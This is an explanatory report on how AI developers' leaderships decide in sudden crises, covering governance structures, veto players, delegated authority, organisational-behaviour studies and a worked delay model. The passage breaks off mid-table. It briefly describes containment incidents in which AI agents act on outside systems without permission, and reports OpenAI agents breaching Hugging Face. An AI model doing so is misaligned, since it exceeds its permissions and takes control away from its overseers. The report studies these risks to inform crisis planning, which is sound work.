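# How AI Developers Decide in a Sudden Crisis: Divided Leadership, Pre-Agreed Rules and Delegated Authority

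## What is a sudden shock, and who decides inside an AI developer?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each has its own procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to build, use or sell. These procedures take time. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, staff first run automated tests of what a new model can do and write up the results. An internal committee reads the report and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a person they have chosen then decides. If the committee thinks it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may mean laboratory studies or assessments by outside testers. The *Preparedness Framework* is an example of a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required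 safeguards.

A *sudden shock* is an event that requires a major decision sooner than the organisation's normal process can produce one. Whether an event qualifies depends on this shortage of time, not on the size of the danger, so the same discovery can be a crisis at one company and routine at another that prepared for it.

### Three kinds of shock

A *capability shock* is the discovery that a model can do something dangerous that its developer had not expected or prepared for. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, restricted access to its Mythos model after internal tests showed it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

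A *misuse shock* is the discovery that people are using a model to cause serious harm. For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to break into other organisations' computers.

In a *containment incident*, a model acts on outside systems without permission during training, testing or internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* traces a wave of similar admissions to the disclosure of this breach.

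How long leaders have to decide depends largely on the *default*, meaning what happens if they don't reach a decision. A capability shock usually leaves the most time, because an unreleased model stays unreleased while people argue. Anthropic restricted Mythos and, less than three months later, was selling the general public Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Leaders have less time if customers already have the model or if the danger begins during development. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, and a model at Critical needs safeguards while OpenAI is still building it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite had begun after a model called Astra came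 near the Critical level for cyberattacks.

In a misuse shock, the harm has already started, and each hour of discussion adds to it. The remedy may be narrow, such as closing a few accounts, which causes the developer little disruption and which staff can often do without involving the leadership. The decision is harder when only withdrawing the whole model would help. Containment incidents tend to leave the least time, because software acts much faster than a committee can meet and the run continues by default.

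### The vocabulary of a group decision

Suppose that on a Friday night a test team finds that a model already on sale gives effective help with attacks on power grids. Unless the leaders act, it stays on sale all weekend. Some of them want to withdraw it at once, and others want a second test first. A *faction* is a group within the leadership that shares aims or beliefs and tends to act together against another group. The two sides here are factions if the same people also took the same sides over the last three releases, but one evening's disagreement is not enough to make them so.

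A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement the company needs to change course. If the chief executive and the head of product must both agree to withdraw the model, both are veto players, and either can keep it on sale by doing nothing. *Decision delay* is the time between the first warning and the action taken on it. If the alarming score arrives at ten on Friday night and the company withdraws the model at four on Sunday afternoon, the delay is 42 hours. This includes any time taken to tell the chief executive about the score.

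The company could have settled some of this beforehand. A *pre-committed decision rule* specifies, before an event, which action follows which trigger and who carries it out. The *trigger* is the observable condition that activates the rule, such as a score above 60 on the power-grid test. *Delegated authority* is power given in advance to a person or team to act without asking their superiors. Rules and delegated authority often go together, but either can exist alone. For example, a rule may reserve the action for the chief executive, and a duty officer may be authorized to halt anything that looks dangerous, without a fixed trigger.

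If the duty officer withdraws the model on Friday night, before anyone has established the facts, that is a *provisional stop*, which lasts until a review ends it. The *restart condition* is what someone must show, and to whom, before the halted work resumes. A rule may also contain an *escape clause*, which lets whoever made the rule set it aside in stated circumstances.

### OpenAI: one decider, with a nonprofit above

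OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads the company's test reports and advises its leadership, which appoints the group's members to one-year terms and picks the chair. Under Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, the leadership (the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates) makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster", so the group is not a veto player. When a risk develops quickly, the group handles the report urgently and its chair coordinates with the leadership on an immediate reaction, but the passage describing this fast track sets no deadline.

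Appendix B dates from April 2025, and the rewrite may alter it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, still refers readers to the appendix for decisions about deployment. The framework also describes an incident response plan, under which teams investigate incidents and, if necessary, act to contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, and states that the review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That wording seems to leave the chief executive's position much as it was.

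The supply of advice has changed, though people dispute by how much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. On either account, different people are responsible for different risks, so Jain may be the first person to see the full extent of a shock that involves several of them.

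The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, sits above the chief executive and controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a social purpose. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or impose a different course. The committee can also stop a release, according to the Delaware attorney general's statement, which was covered in Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, calls this an "effective approval right" but evidently doubts how it works in practice. The right is of little use in a containment incident when no release is under way. The committee must then rely on the board's general power to reverse decisions, and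 someone must inform the committee in time.

The OpenAI Foundation can have the chief executive dismissed in two steps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Those directors can then remove the chief executive, as a company's board ordinarily can. Accounts differ on whether anyone else can remove a director. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes the power to remove directors as exclusive to the Foundation, whereas Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats only the Foundation's right to appoint them as exclusive.

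The bigger weakness was that the two boards had nearly the same members. At the restructuring in October 2025, only Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* pointed out. The Foundation's directors were a weak check on the company's board because most of them would have had to dismiss themselves. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, serve outside the company's board within a year. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, with only a non-voting observer's seat at the company. If nothing else has changed, he and Kolter are now the two Foundation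 directors outside the company's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sits on the Foundation's board, which dismissed him in November 2023 and soon took him back.

Staff do not always treat these lines of authority as settled. When OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their protest in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee, the advisory group and a Mission Advisory Council, which Appendix B gives no role.

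### Anthropic: founders and a trust

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive decided on releases together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven founders. The two had to inform the board before a release but did not need its consent. If both had to agree, the officer could veto a release, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

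The company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The published terms of the listing leave the first decision in a shock with management, but they affect who could overrule or replace management afterwards.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake, appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. The trust's power comes from a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. It does not run day-to-day operations, as The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) also notes. To stop something the chief executive wants to continue, the trustees would have to persuade their directors, or replace them and wait for the new ones to act. That could take days even if everybody agreed.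 The board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its lead independent director is Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, according to a separate Financial Express article on the insiders' shareholdings.

The founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each of the seven has one vote on how to use it. Their ordinary shares add about 1.6% each, so together they hold roughly 61% of the votes. This block ends only if, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the share, after which a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. That process is too slow to change who controls these votes during a sudden shock.

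Founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust. All seven founders must agree, so any one of them can veto it, and so must a majority of voting shareholders. If the founders' special share counts in the shareholder vote, the seven could supply that majority themselves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold a model back for further tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley observed that the trust and the founders were aligned when Anthropic delayed Mythos, and that they thought they were ahead of their rivals at the time. The delay is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if they disagreed.

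### Google DeepMind and Meta: parts of larger companies

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the elements it finds across developers' frameworks, though it stresses that each policy is different. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, so Google's chief executive ranks above DeepMind's. Google's framework of February 2025 left approval of a response plan to internal bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or a company-wide compliance council. An outsider cannot tell from that list which of them would decide in a given crisis.

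Meta's framework of the same month left the judgement to unnamed senior decision-makers. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and board chair, and he controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the directors who could in theory dismiss him owe their seats to him. Both frameworks are well over a year old, and either company may make these decisions differently now.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who can dismiss the decider |
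|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Foundation board; its safety committee can stop a release | Company board, whose directors the Foundation can replace |
| Anthropic | Internal and outside experts | Chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | Company board | Company board; the trust can replace four of its seven directors |
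| Google DeepMind | Safety and research staff | One or more internal councils (2025 framework) | Google's management | Google's management |
| Meta | Internal and outside researchers | Unnamed senior decision-makers (2025 framework) | Chief executive | Chief executive, who controls the vote for the board above him |

### Disagreement over facts and over aims

Leaders who split in a shock may disagree about whether the danger is real, or about how much delay is worth. Simple arithmetic separates these two disagreements. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm if it is real and the company carries on, and *C* the loss from stopping. If stopping would prevent the harm, a leader who weighs expected losses stops when *pH* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C/H*.

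Suppose two directors would both stop if the chance of harm were above 5%, but one puts it at 2% and the other at 10%. They disagree about a fact, and a good test could settle it. Now suppose both put the chance at 10%, but one considers the harm fifty times as bad as delay and the other considers it five times as bad. The first has a threshold of 2% and wants to stop, while the second has a threshold of 20% and wants to carry on. They differ over aims, and further testing will bring them to the same decision only if it moves their shared estimate below 2% or above 20%.

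Resolving disputes over facts takes evidence and enough time to collect it. OpenAI's deep dives can provide evidence, and the advisory group can also ask independent experts. A provisional stop can allow time for this. Some factual questions will still stay open. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, but his forecast for the full automation of AI research ranged from several months to several years. A weekend of testing would not narrow that range by much.

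To settle a dispute over aims, a developer needs either someone with the right to decide or an earlier agreement. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had paused training of its most capable models in September and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported. People can agree on how large that disadvantage was and still disagree about whether the pause was worth it. Personal wealth may also influence them. Each Anthropic founder holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and Tallarita expects the share price to react to safety decisions that hurt profits.

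One approach is to bar directors from considering certain aims. Under the California Department of Justice's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This removes one source of conflict on the board, though management makes the first decision in a shock. Directors can also still disagree about what the mission requires, because it is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and a director can sincerely believe that delay withholds those benefits.

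The other approach is to agree on the threshold before a crisis. Setting a numerical trigger in effect does this, because whoever sets it has to decide how much evidence of danger justifies stopping.

During a crisis, the two kinds of dispute are easy to confuse. A leader who thinks delay is too expensive can ask for one more test instead of saying so, and a leader who wants to stop regardless of the odds can call every test inadequate. Asking each side what result would change its mind helps distinguish the two. If neither side can name one, the argument is probably not about the facts.

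## How do leadership groups behave when a threat is sudden?

The best-known account of how groups respond to danger is the *threat-rigidity thesis*. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations react to threats in much the same way, by taking in less information, concentrating control in fewer hands and falling back on habit. *Changes in the work environment for creativity* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) summarises the theory's definition of a threat as an event in which people see harm coming to their vital interests.

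When a threat appears, people first attend to fewer things and use fewer sources of information. Influence over the decision then passes to fewer people, who sit higher in the hierarchy. Finally, the group does whatever it has practised most. Suppose a developer has always dealt with bad test results by adding a filter and releasing on time. If the thesis is right, its leaders would be especially likely to add a filter in a crisis, even if the new danger called for withdrawing the model.

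Staw and colleagues thought that falling back on habit under threat could help as well as harm. Habit works well against a threat that people have trained for. Closing malicious users' accounts is a practised response, so some rigidity may do little damage in a misuse shock, but habit is a poorer guide in a capability shock.

The threat rigidity thesis came from a review of earlier research, including mid-century experiments on individuals under stress, and not from new data. It is still unclear which kinds of threat produce rigidity, and in what conditions. DeBode and Mazzei (2025) reviewed the later studies in *Old Habits Die Hard* and asked researchers to answer both questions. Training may weaken the effect. In *Reexamining threat rigidity*, Plotnick and Turoff (2009) point to the methods airlines use to teach crews to work together, and to the practices of organisations that run dangerous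 operations with few accidents.

### Stressed pairs in a Navy laboratory

If control becomes more concentrated under threat, subordinates should defer more to their leaders, and leaders should listen less to their subordinates. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested both predictions on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school.

Each student watched a recording on closed-circuit television that he believed was a live partner. The partner was either "Lieutenant Webster", who outranked the student, or "Seaman Webster", who ranked below him. For each of 25 slides, the student said which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw his partner's answer and then made a final choice. Neither pattern was clearly right, and the experimenters arranged for the partner to disagree on most slides.

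To create stress, the experimenters told half of the students that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task, and that only their own score would count for the team. No gas was released. The experimenters measured how often a student kept his own answer after a disagreement.

| Student's position | Kept own answer, no stress | Kept own answer, stress |
|---|---|---|
| Junior to partner | 57.0% | 41.1% |
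| Senior to partner | 73.3% | 59.5% |

Juniors deferred more under stress, as the thesis predicts. Seniors also deferred more often, by about 14 percentage points, although the thesis predicts that they would become more stubborn. The overall effect of stress was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the difference between the ranks was not (p = 0.79). With only 78 participants, the study could have missed a small difference.

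The result for senior students is encouraging, but a chief executive would probably listen less well than they did. A chief executive who accepts a warning may have to cancel a release and explain it to investors, whereas the students had nothing to lose by changing their minds about a checkerboard. Leaders in a shock can also often remove the threat by doing well, which the students couldn't do.

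The result for junior students is more worrying, because a leader who wants advice is worse off if the advisers just agree. Driskell and Salas cite an earlier study in which airline captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during simulated landings. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control. Training only the junior person to speak up may not solve this. In another experiment they cite, lower-status members trained in assertiveness took part somewhat more, but higher-status members reacted with hostility. Driskell and Salas therefore recommend training both groups together.

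### Crises in which control did not move upwards

Driskell and Salas accepted that a large organisation might still centralise under stress, with its leader relying on a few trusted subordinates. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin examined crises in governments and other large organisations in a 1993 article, which Boin (2008) reprinted in the collection *Crisis Management*. They agreed that a small group at the top often takes over, particularly in international crises. They also collected cases that followed seven other patterns:

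- *Informal decentralisation*: people closer to events take over although nobody has formally given them the authority.
- *Formal decentralisation*: leaders delegate authority in advance. American presidents, for instance, authorised some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if an attack destroyed Washington.
- *Bureaucratic politics*: agencies compete and bargain, so the response is the sum of what each of them does.
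- *Non-decision*: leaders overlook a choice, leave it to others or decide against acting.
- *Paralysis*: events overwhelm the people in charge and the default takes effect.
- *Situational dominance*: people on the spot have to act before they can consult anyone.
- *Strategic evasion*: leaders insist that the crisis is somebody else's responsibility.

The Apollo 13 Moon mission is an example of informal decentralisation. After an explosion on board, managers on the ground still wanted to attempt the landing, while the astronauts, who had felt the jolt, took the damage more seriously. Ground control gradually gave the crew a larger part in deciding how to get home. The police did not decentralise in this way at Brussels' Heysel football stadium in 1985. Officers saw fighting grow over about 25 minutes, but their orders were vague, they couldn't reach their section's commander, and they weren't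 allowed to contact anyone higher in the chain of command. The violence set off a panic in which 39 people died.

Centralisation can also put the wrong person in charge. Xue (2022), in *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, distinguishes teams in which power centres on the leader from teams in which it centres on the expert. At an AI developer, the leader and the expert will often be different people, since the engineer who ran an alarming test probably understands it better than the chief executive. 't Hart and colleagues write that a small group at the top can receive more information than it can handle, which is one reason it may pass decisions back down.

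They also hypothesize that rival agencies tend to put their differences aside when people believe they have only minutes or hours, and that the rivalry returns as people come to think they have more time. In an AI developer, this would mean that factions argue less about halting a containment incident than about when to resume work afterwards. Capability shocks, which usually leave more time, would give factions the most room to argue from the start.

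The hypothesis is plausible, but the article illustrates it without testing it. Its cases are meant to show that alternatives to centralisation exist, so they cannot be used to estimate how often each one occurs.

### Fast and slow decisions in eight computer firms

A leadership group may centralise a decision and still take a long time to make it. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied this in eight American microcomputer makers with 50 to 500 employees. In 1984 and 1985 her team interviewed every member of each firm's top management and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a product or form an alliance. The interviewers asked about events and dates before asking for opinions.

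The four fast firms took between six weeks and four months over each decision, and the other four took between six and eighteen months. Eisenhardt gives the averages as 2.8 and 14 months, though the durations she lists average 2.4 and 12. Either way, the slow firms took about five times as long. She measured from the first deliberate step, such as calling a meeting, so her figures exclude any time during which executives ignored a problem. Decision delay, which runs from the first warning, would have been longer.

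She found no link between how fast a firm decided and how concentrated power was in its chief executive. Having the authority to decide did not give chief executives the information, time or confidence they needed. The autocratic head of Alpha, one of the slow firms, spent most of a year working alone on a plan for a new product. His whole team opposed it when he presented it. With the annual meeting less than a month away, he picked a different product without consulting anyone.

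She also found no link between speed and the amount of conflict, which she measured by how far executives differed over goals and policies and how often they openly disagreed. The fast teams argued too, but they had a way to end their arguments.

All four fast firms used a procedure that one of their vice presidents called *consensus with qualification*. The whole team discusses the choice and tries to agree. If it can't, the chief executive decides, often together with the executive whose area is most affected. At a firm called Forefront, some executives wanted a new product to answer a competitor, others feared it would take engineers away from a better one, and others preferred to extend an existing product. They held several meetings, and at the last one the chief executive chose, although some vice presidents still disagreed. The decision took two months.

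Presidential, a firm that made decisions slowly, used only the first half of this procedure. Its executives debated for a year whether to develop a product with an American partner, and its head of research said that consensus "essentially gave everyone veto power". The argument ended after several opponents had left the company and no other option remained. The next section explains why adding such veto players makes change harder.

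Eisenhardt thinks that consensus with qualification works partly because executives like it, since most want to be heard but do not especially want to make choices outside their own areas. *Strategy as Strategic Decision Making*, a later article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends the same procedure to keep decisions moving.

The fast teams shared other habits that would matter in a shock. They followed current figures closely and held an average of 2.5 regular operations meetings a week, so they noticed problems sooner and were used to responding together. They also compared several options at once, so they had a fallback. One firm, Zap, was negotiating with several possible partners when its first choice withdrew, and it quickly made a deal with the second. Zap's executives also set milestones that would trigger a sale of shares to the public, similar to a pre-committed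 decision rule. Each fast team's chief executive had at least one experienced confidant, in one case a consultant hired for the purpose.

Under OpenAI's procedure, the chief executive can end an argument, which is the important feature of consensus with qualification. Anthropic's 2024 policy may have lacked this feature. If the Responsible Scaling Officer had a veto, a disagreement with the chief executive would have left the model unreleased unless the board stepped in. That may be the right default for a release, but requiring both to agree before withdrawing a model would be dangerous, because a disagreement would leave it on sale.

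Eisenhardt's evidence has weaknesses. She drew her propositions from the same eight firms she used to illustrate them, and she said the propositions still needed testing. The fast firms also did better commercially, but their success may have made it easier to decide quickly. All the decisions were commercial, and a mistake mainly hurt the firm itself. An AI developer that quickly makes the wrong choice about a dangerous model can hurt many other people. The study therefore supports having someone who can end an argument, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that person will choose well.

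### When the team is already divided

Secret manoeuvring seems to have slowed Eisenhardt's firms, though open disagreement did not. A companion study by Eisenhardt and L. J. Bourgeois (1988) examined executive politics, including forming coalitions behind the scenes, withholding information and controlling agendas. A faction that behaves this way in a shock can do more damage than one that argues loudly, because the decision-maker may not know what it has withheld.

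Some teams are more likely to divide than others. In *Demographic Diversity and Faultlines* (1998), Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the idea of a *faultline*, a line along which a group could split because several differences between its members coincide. For example, a company might have six leaders, three who are researchers and three who run the business. The faultline is strong if the three researchers are also the only founders, and weaker if each camp includes both founders and later arrivals.

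A faultline can have no effect on a group for years. The six leaders may work together happily until an event involves what divides them. A capability shock might be such an event, because it brings research judgement into conflict with revenue.

*Demographic Faultlines*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Sherry Thatcher and Pankaj Patel, found that teams with stronger faultlines, or divisions along characteristics such as sex, race, age and length of service, had more conflict, held together less well and performed worse. The associations were stronger in laboratories than in real workplaces, so experiments may exaggerate the problem. Factions in an AI developer may instead form around beliefs about risk, and the meta-analysis is only indirect evidence about those.

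What the two sides argue about also matters. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn, distinguished three kinds of conflict within groups. Personal friction and conflict over who should do what were both associated with worse results. Disagreement about the task itself had almost no average association with performance, though the association was more favourable in top management teams and in studies where task disagreement was less closely linked to personal friction.

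This fits Eisenhardt's observation that fast teams disagreed about products and strategies without stalling. It also gives a developer a reason to agree before a crisis on who will decide. Leaders who argue about who decides during a shock add a harmful kind of conflict to their disagreement about what to do, which may be harmless. However, all of these results are correlations, and teams may quarrel because they are failing.

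### From small groups to a large developer

The Navy experiment involved pairs of strangers, and the largest firm Eisenhardt studied four decades ago had 500 employees. A leading AI developer is much larger, but size matters more for some findings than for others. Eisenhardt interviewed five to nine people at each firm, and the group that argues over a model at a large developer may be no bigger. Her findings on how a handful of executives end an argument could therefore apply quite well.

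Her findings about information probably apply less well. The head of a small computer firm could watch orders and engineering schedules directly. At OpenAI, test results reach the chief executive through other people, any of whom may soften a warning or wait for more evidence, and the Navy results suggest that junior staff will defer more under stress. Having a single decision-maker doesn't help if the warning doesn't reach that person.

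None of the eight firms had an overseer like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust. If such an overseer can reverse the chief executive, consensus with qualification may lead to a new argument after it settles the first. Many sudden shocks allow hours or days for a decision, and neither study observed a group deciding something serious on that timescale. Students chose between checkerboards in moments, and executives chose strategies over months.

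### October 1962

On October 16, 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers, later called the Executive Committee, and they deliberated in secret for most of a week.

In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers first disagreed about how serious the danger was. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that it made little difference whether a missile that hit the United States came from Cuba or from Moscow. Kennedy and others thought the missile sites in Cuba were a significant new threat that called for a quick response. According to 't Hart and colleagues, the government might have chosen to do nothing if McNamara's view had prevailed. The disagreement faded, and the advisers came to agree on the threat and on how little time they had.

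The committee advising Kennedy on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba never agreed on what to do. One group wanted to bomb the sites, and another wanted a naval blockade that would leave room for negotiation. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October 1962, six days after he learned of the sites. The military chiefs still favoured an attack, but Kennedy could act anyway because the committee only advised him and no member could veto his decision.

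This was consensus with qualification, in Eisenhardt's terms, but under far greater danger. The six days also helped, because they gave the advisers time to compare the air strike with the blockade and Kennedy time to hear objections to both. A capability shock may allow similar time to deliberate, but a containment incident probably won't.

The two main factions in Washington also both wanted to change course, because by default the Soviet Union would finish the sites. Factions in an AI developer may not share such a goal. If one faction is content with the default, it gains from every day of argument, and a decider who waits for agreement in practice sides with that faction.

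Kennedy's authority also did not give him full control of events. McNamara clashed with naval commanders over where and how to run the blockade. 't Hart and colleagues attribute the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane at the height of the crisis to local Soviet commanders who improvised under time pressure. A chief executive who orders a model's withdrawal likewise depends on staff to carry it out as intended, and on other staff not to act first.

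Much of what people believe about the Cuban missile crisis comes from Graham Allison's 1971 book *Essence of Decision*, which used the crisis to present three models of how governments decide. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) concluded that all three needed substantial reworking. The crisis is also a single case, and people remember it partly because it ended without a nuclear war. The arrangement that let Kennedy impose a blockade over his generals' objections would also have let him order the air strike over everyone else's.

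## When does disagreement between factions block action?

None of Kennedy's advisers had a veto. When several people do, disagreement can keep the default in place even if everyone thinks it is bad. Economists and political scientists have studied this mostly in governments, where a budget or a reform can stall for years. Their reasoning applies to a company's leadership better than the timescales they studied do.

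### Veto players and the default

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared countries by how easily they can change policy. His veto players, whose agreement is needed for a change, are presidents, chambers of parliament and the parties in a coalition. He argued that change becomes harder as their number grows, as their aims move further apart, and as the members of each agree more closely. A strong faultline may produce a disciplined faction, which is harder to overcome than a loose group because nobody can win over only some of its members.

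Suppose a developer learns that one of its models helps attackers, and its leaders place the possible responses on a scale from 0 (carry on) to 10 (full shutdown). The head of product prefers 2, the chief executive 5 and the head of safety 9. All three must agree, and each accepts a response only if it is closer to their preference than the default is.

| Veto player | Prefers | Accepts if the default is 0 | Accepts if the default is 10 |
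|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | 2 | Above 0 and below 4 | Anything below 10 |
| Chief executive | 5 | Above 0 and below 10 | Above 0 and below 10 |
| Head of safety | 9 | Anything above 0 | Above 8 and below 10 |
| All three together | | Above 0 and below 4 | Above 8 and below 10 |

The same people with the same opinions end up below 4 in one case and above 8 in the other. The default is close to 0 for a model already on sale and close to 10 for an unreleased one, so the kind of shock may matter more than how well anyone argues. Tsebelis uses the usual term "status quo" but remarks that "default solution" would be more accurate. He also notes that a system has to be decisive when the default is harmful.

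A default in the middle of the scale is the hardest to move. If staff have already added a filter, which counts as a 3, the head of product will accept only responses between 1 and 3, and the head of safety only those above 3. No change is acceptable to both, and the same is true of every default from 2 to 9. A half-measure on Friday night can therefore prevent a fuller response on Saturday, unless new evidence changes somebody's preference. The leaders could avoid this by moving the default to 10, which they would do by agreeing that a full shutdown will replace the filter on Monday unless they decide otherwise.

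Counting veto players can mislead. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) shows that a veto player who stands between two others changes nothing, because that player accepts anything the outer two both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". The chief executive at 5 is absorbed, and so would be ten more executives between 2 and 9. A single newcomer at 1 would lower the top of the acceptable range from 4 to 2. Extra signatures do take time in practice, because someone has to find each executive and explain the problem, but the executive whose preference is closest to the default matters most.

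Changing the voting rule can end that person's power to block action. If two votes out of three were enough, the chief executive and the head of safety could move from 0 to any response below 10. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Union, where decisions in the Council of Ministers had in practice required unanimity. After the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, the Union adopted hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed its single market within five years. The new rule probably helped, though the governments that signed the act presumably also wanted the single market.

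Who makes the proposal also matters. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled officials who want the largest possible budget and can offer voters a single figure to take or leave. The worse the consequences of a refusal, the larger the budget voters will approve. The model suited school budgets in Oregon, where a board needed voters' approval to exceed a legal limit that depended on the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. The model implies that, other things being equal, a district with a lower limit could end up with a larger budget.

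Suppose two votes are enough and only the head of safety can make a proposal. With a default of 0 on the response scale, she can get the 9 she wants, because the chief executive, at 5, is closer to 9 than to 0. With a default of 3, he accepts nothing above 7, so she must settle for slightly less than 7. A frightening default therefore gives great power to whoever makes the only proposal, which helps if the proposal is good. Under unanimity, the head of product would still hold her below 4.

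The arithmetic assumes that a leader minds a response that is two points too strong as much as one that is two points too weak. A head of product who fears overreaction more than delay would accept an even narrower range. The arithmetic also treats the response as a single number, but leaders can bargain over other things too. The head of product might accept a 6 in return for more engineers next year, and the leaders would then argue about who pays for them.

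### Waiting for the other side to give in

Factions can agree that something must change and still leave the default in place, because each hopes that the other will bear the burden. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses this idea to explain why governments let budget deficits grow for years after everyone accepts that they can't last. Alesina and Drazen borrowed a model from biology, the *war of attrition*, in which two animals fight over a prize, fighting harms both, and the one that holds out longer wins.

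France in the 1920s is their main example. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. The Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and the Socialists wanted a tax on capital, so both voted the plan down. Parliament then did nothing about the deficit for eighteen months, while inflation rose sharply and money left the country. Raymond Poincaré's 1926 programme, which finally worked, closely resembled one he had put forward in 1924.

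A simple version of the model, with two identical factions and payoffs that both sides know, gives a formula for the delay. Suppose withdrawing and repairing an AI model will cost a company $100 million. The faction that gives in will bear $70 million of this out of its own projects and the other will bear $30 million, so winning is worth V = $40 million more than losing. Suppose each day of deadlock costs each faction c = $2 million.

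1. A faction that holds out for one more short moment, *dt*, pays *c dt*.
2. If its rival gives in at a rate of *h* per day, the chance that this happens during the moment is *h dt*, so the expected gain from holding out is *hV dt*.
3. If the gain were larger than the cost, the faction would certainly wait, and if it were smaller, the faction would give in at once. A stand-off in which neither side can predict the other therefore requires the two to be equal, so *hV = c* and *h = c/V*. Here that is 2/40, or 5% a day.
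4. The rival makes the same calculation, so each side gives in at the rate *c/V*. The chance that one or the other does so is *2c/V*, or about 10% a day.
5. When an event has a constant rate, the average wait for it is one divided by that rate. The expected delay is therefore *V/(2c)*, which is 10 days.

The wait varies a lot around this average. The factions have about a 37% chance of still being deadlocked after 10 days, and about a 14% chance after 20. Each spends $20 million on average, so together they spend $40 million, the whole value of the prize.

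So far the factions have paid for the delay themselves. In a misuse shock, strangers pay most of it. Keep the total cost of delay at $4 million a day, but let outsiders bear part of it:

| Share that outsiders bear | Daily cost to each faction | Expected delay | Factions' total cost | Outsiders' total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | 10 days | $40 million | $0 |
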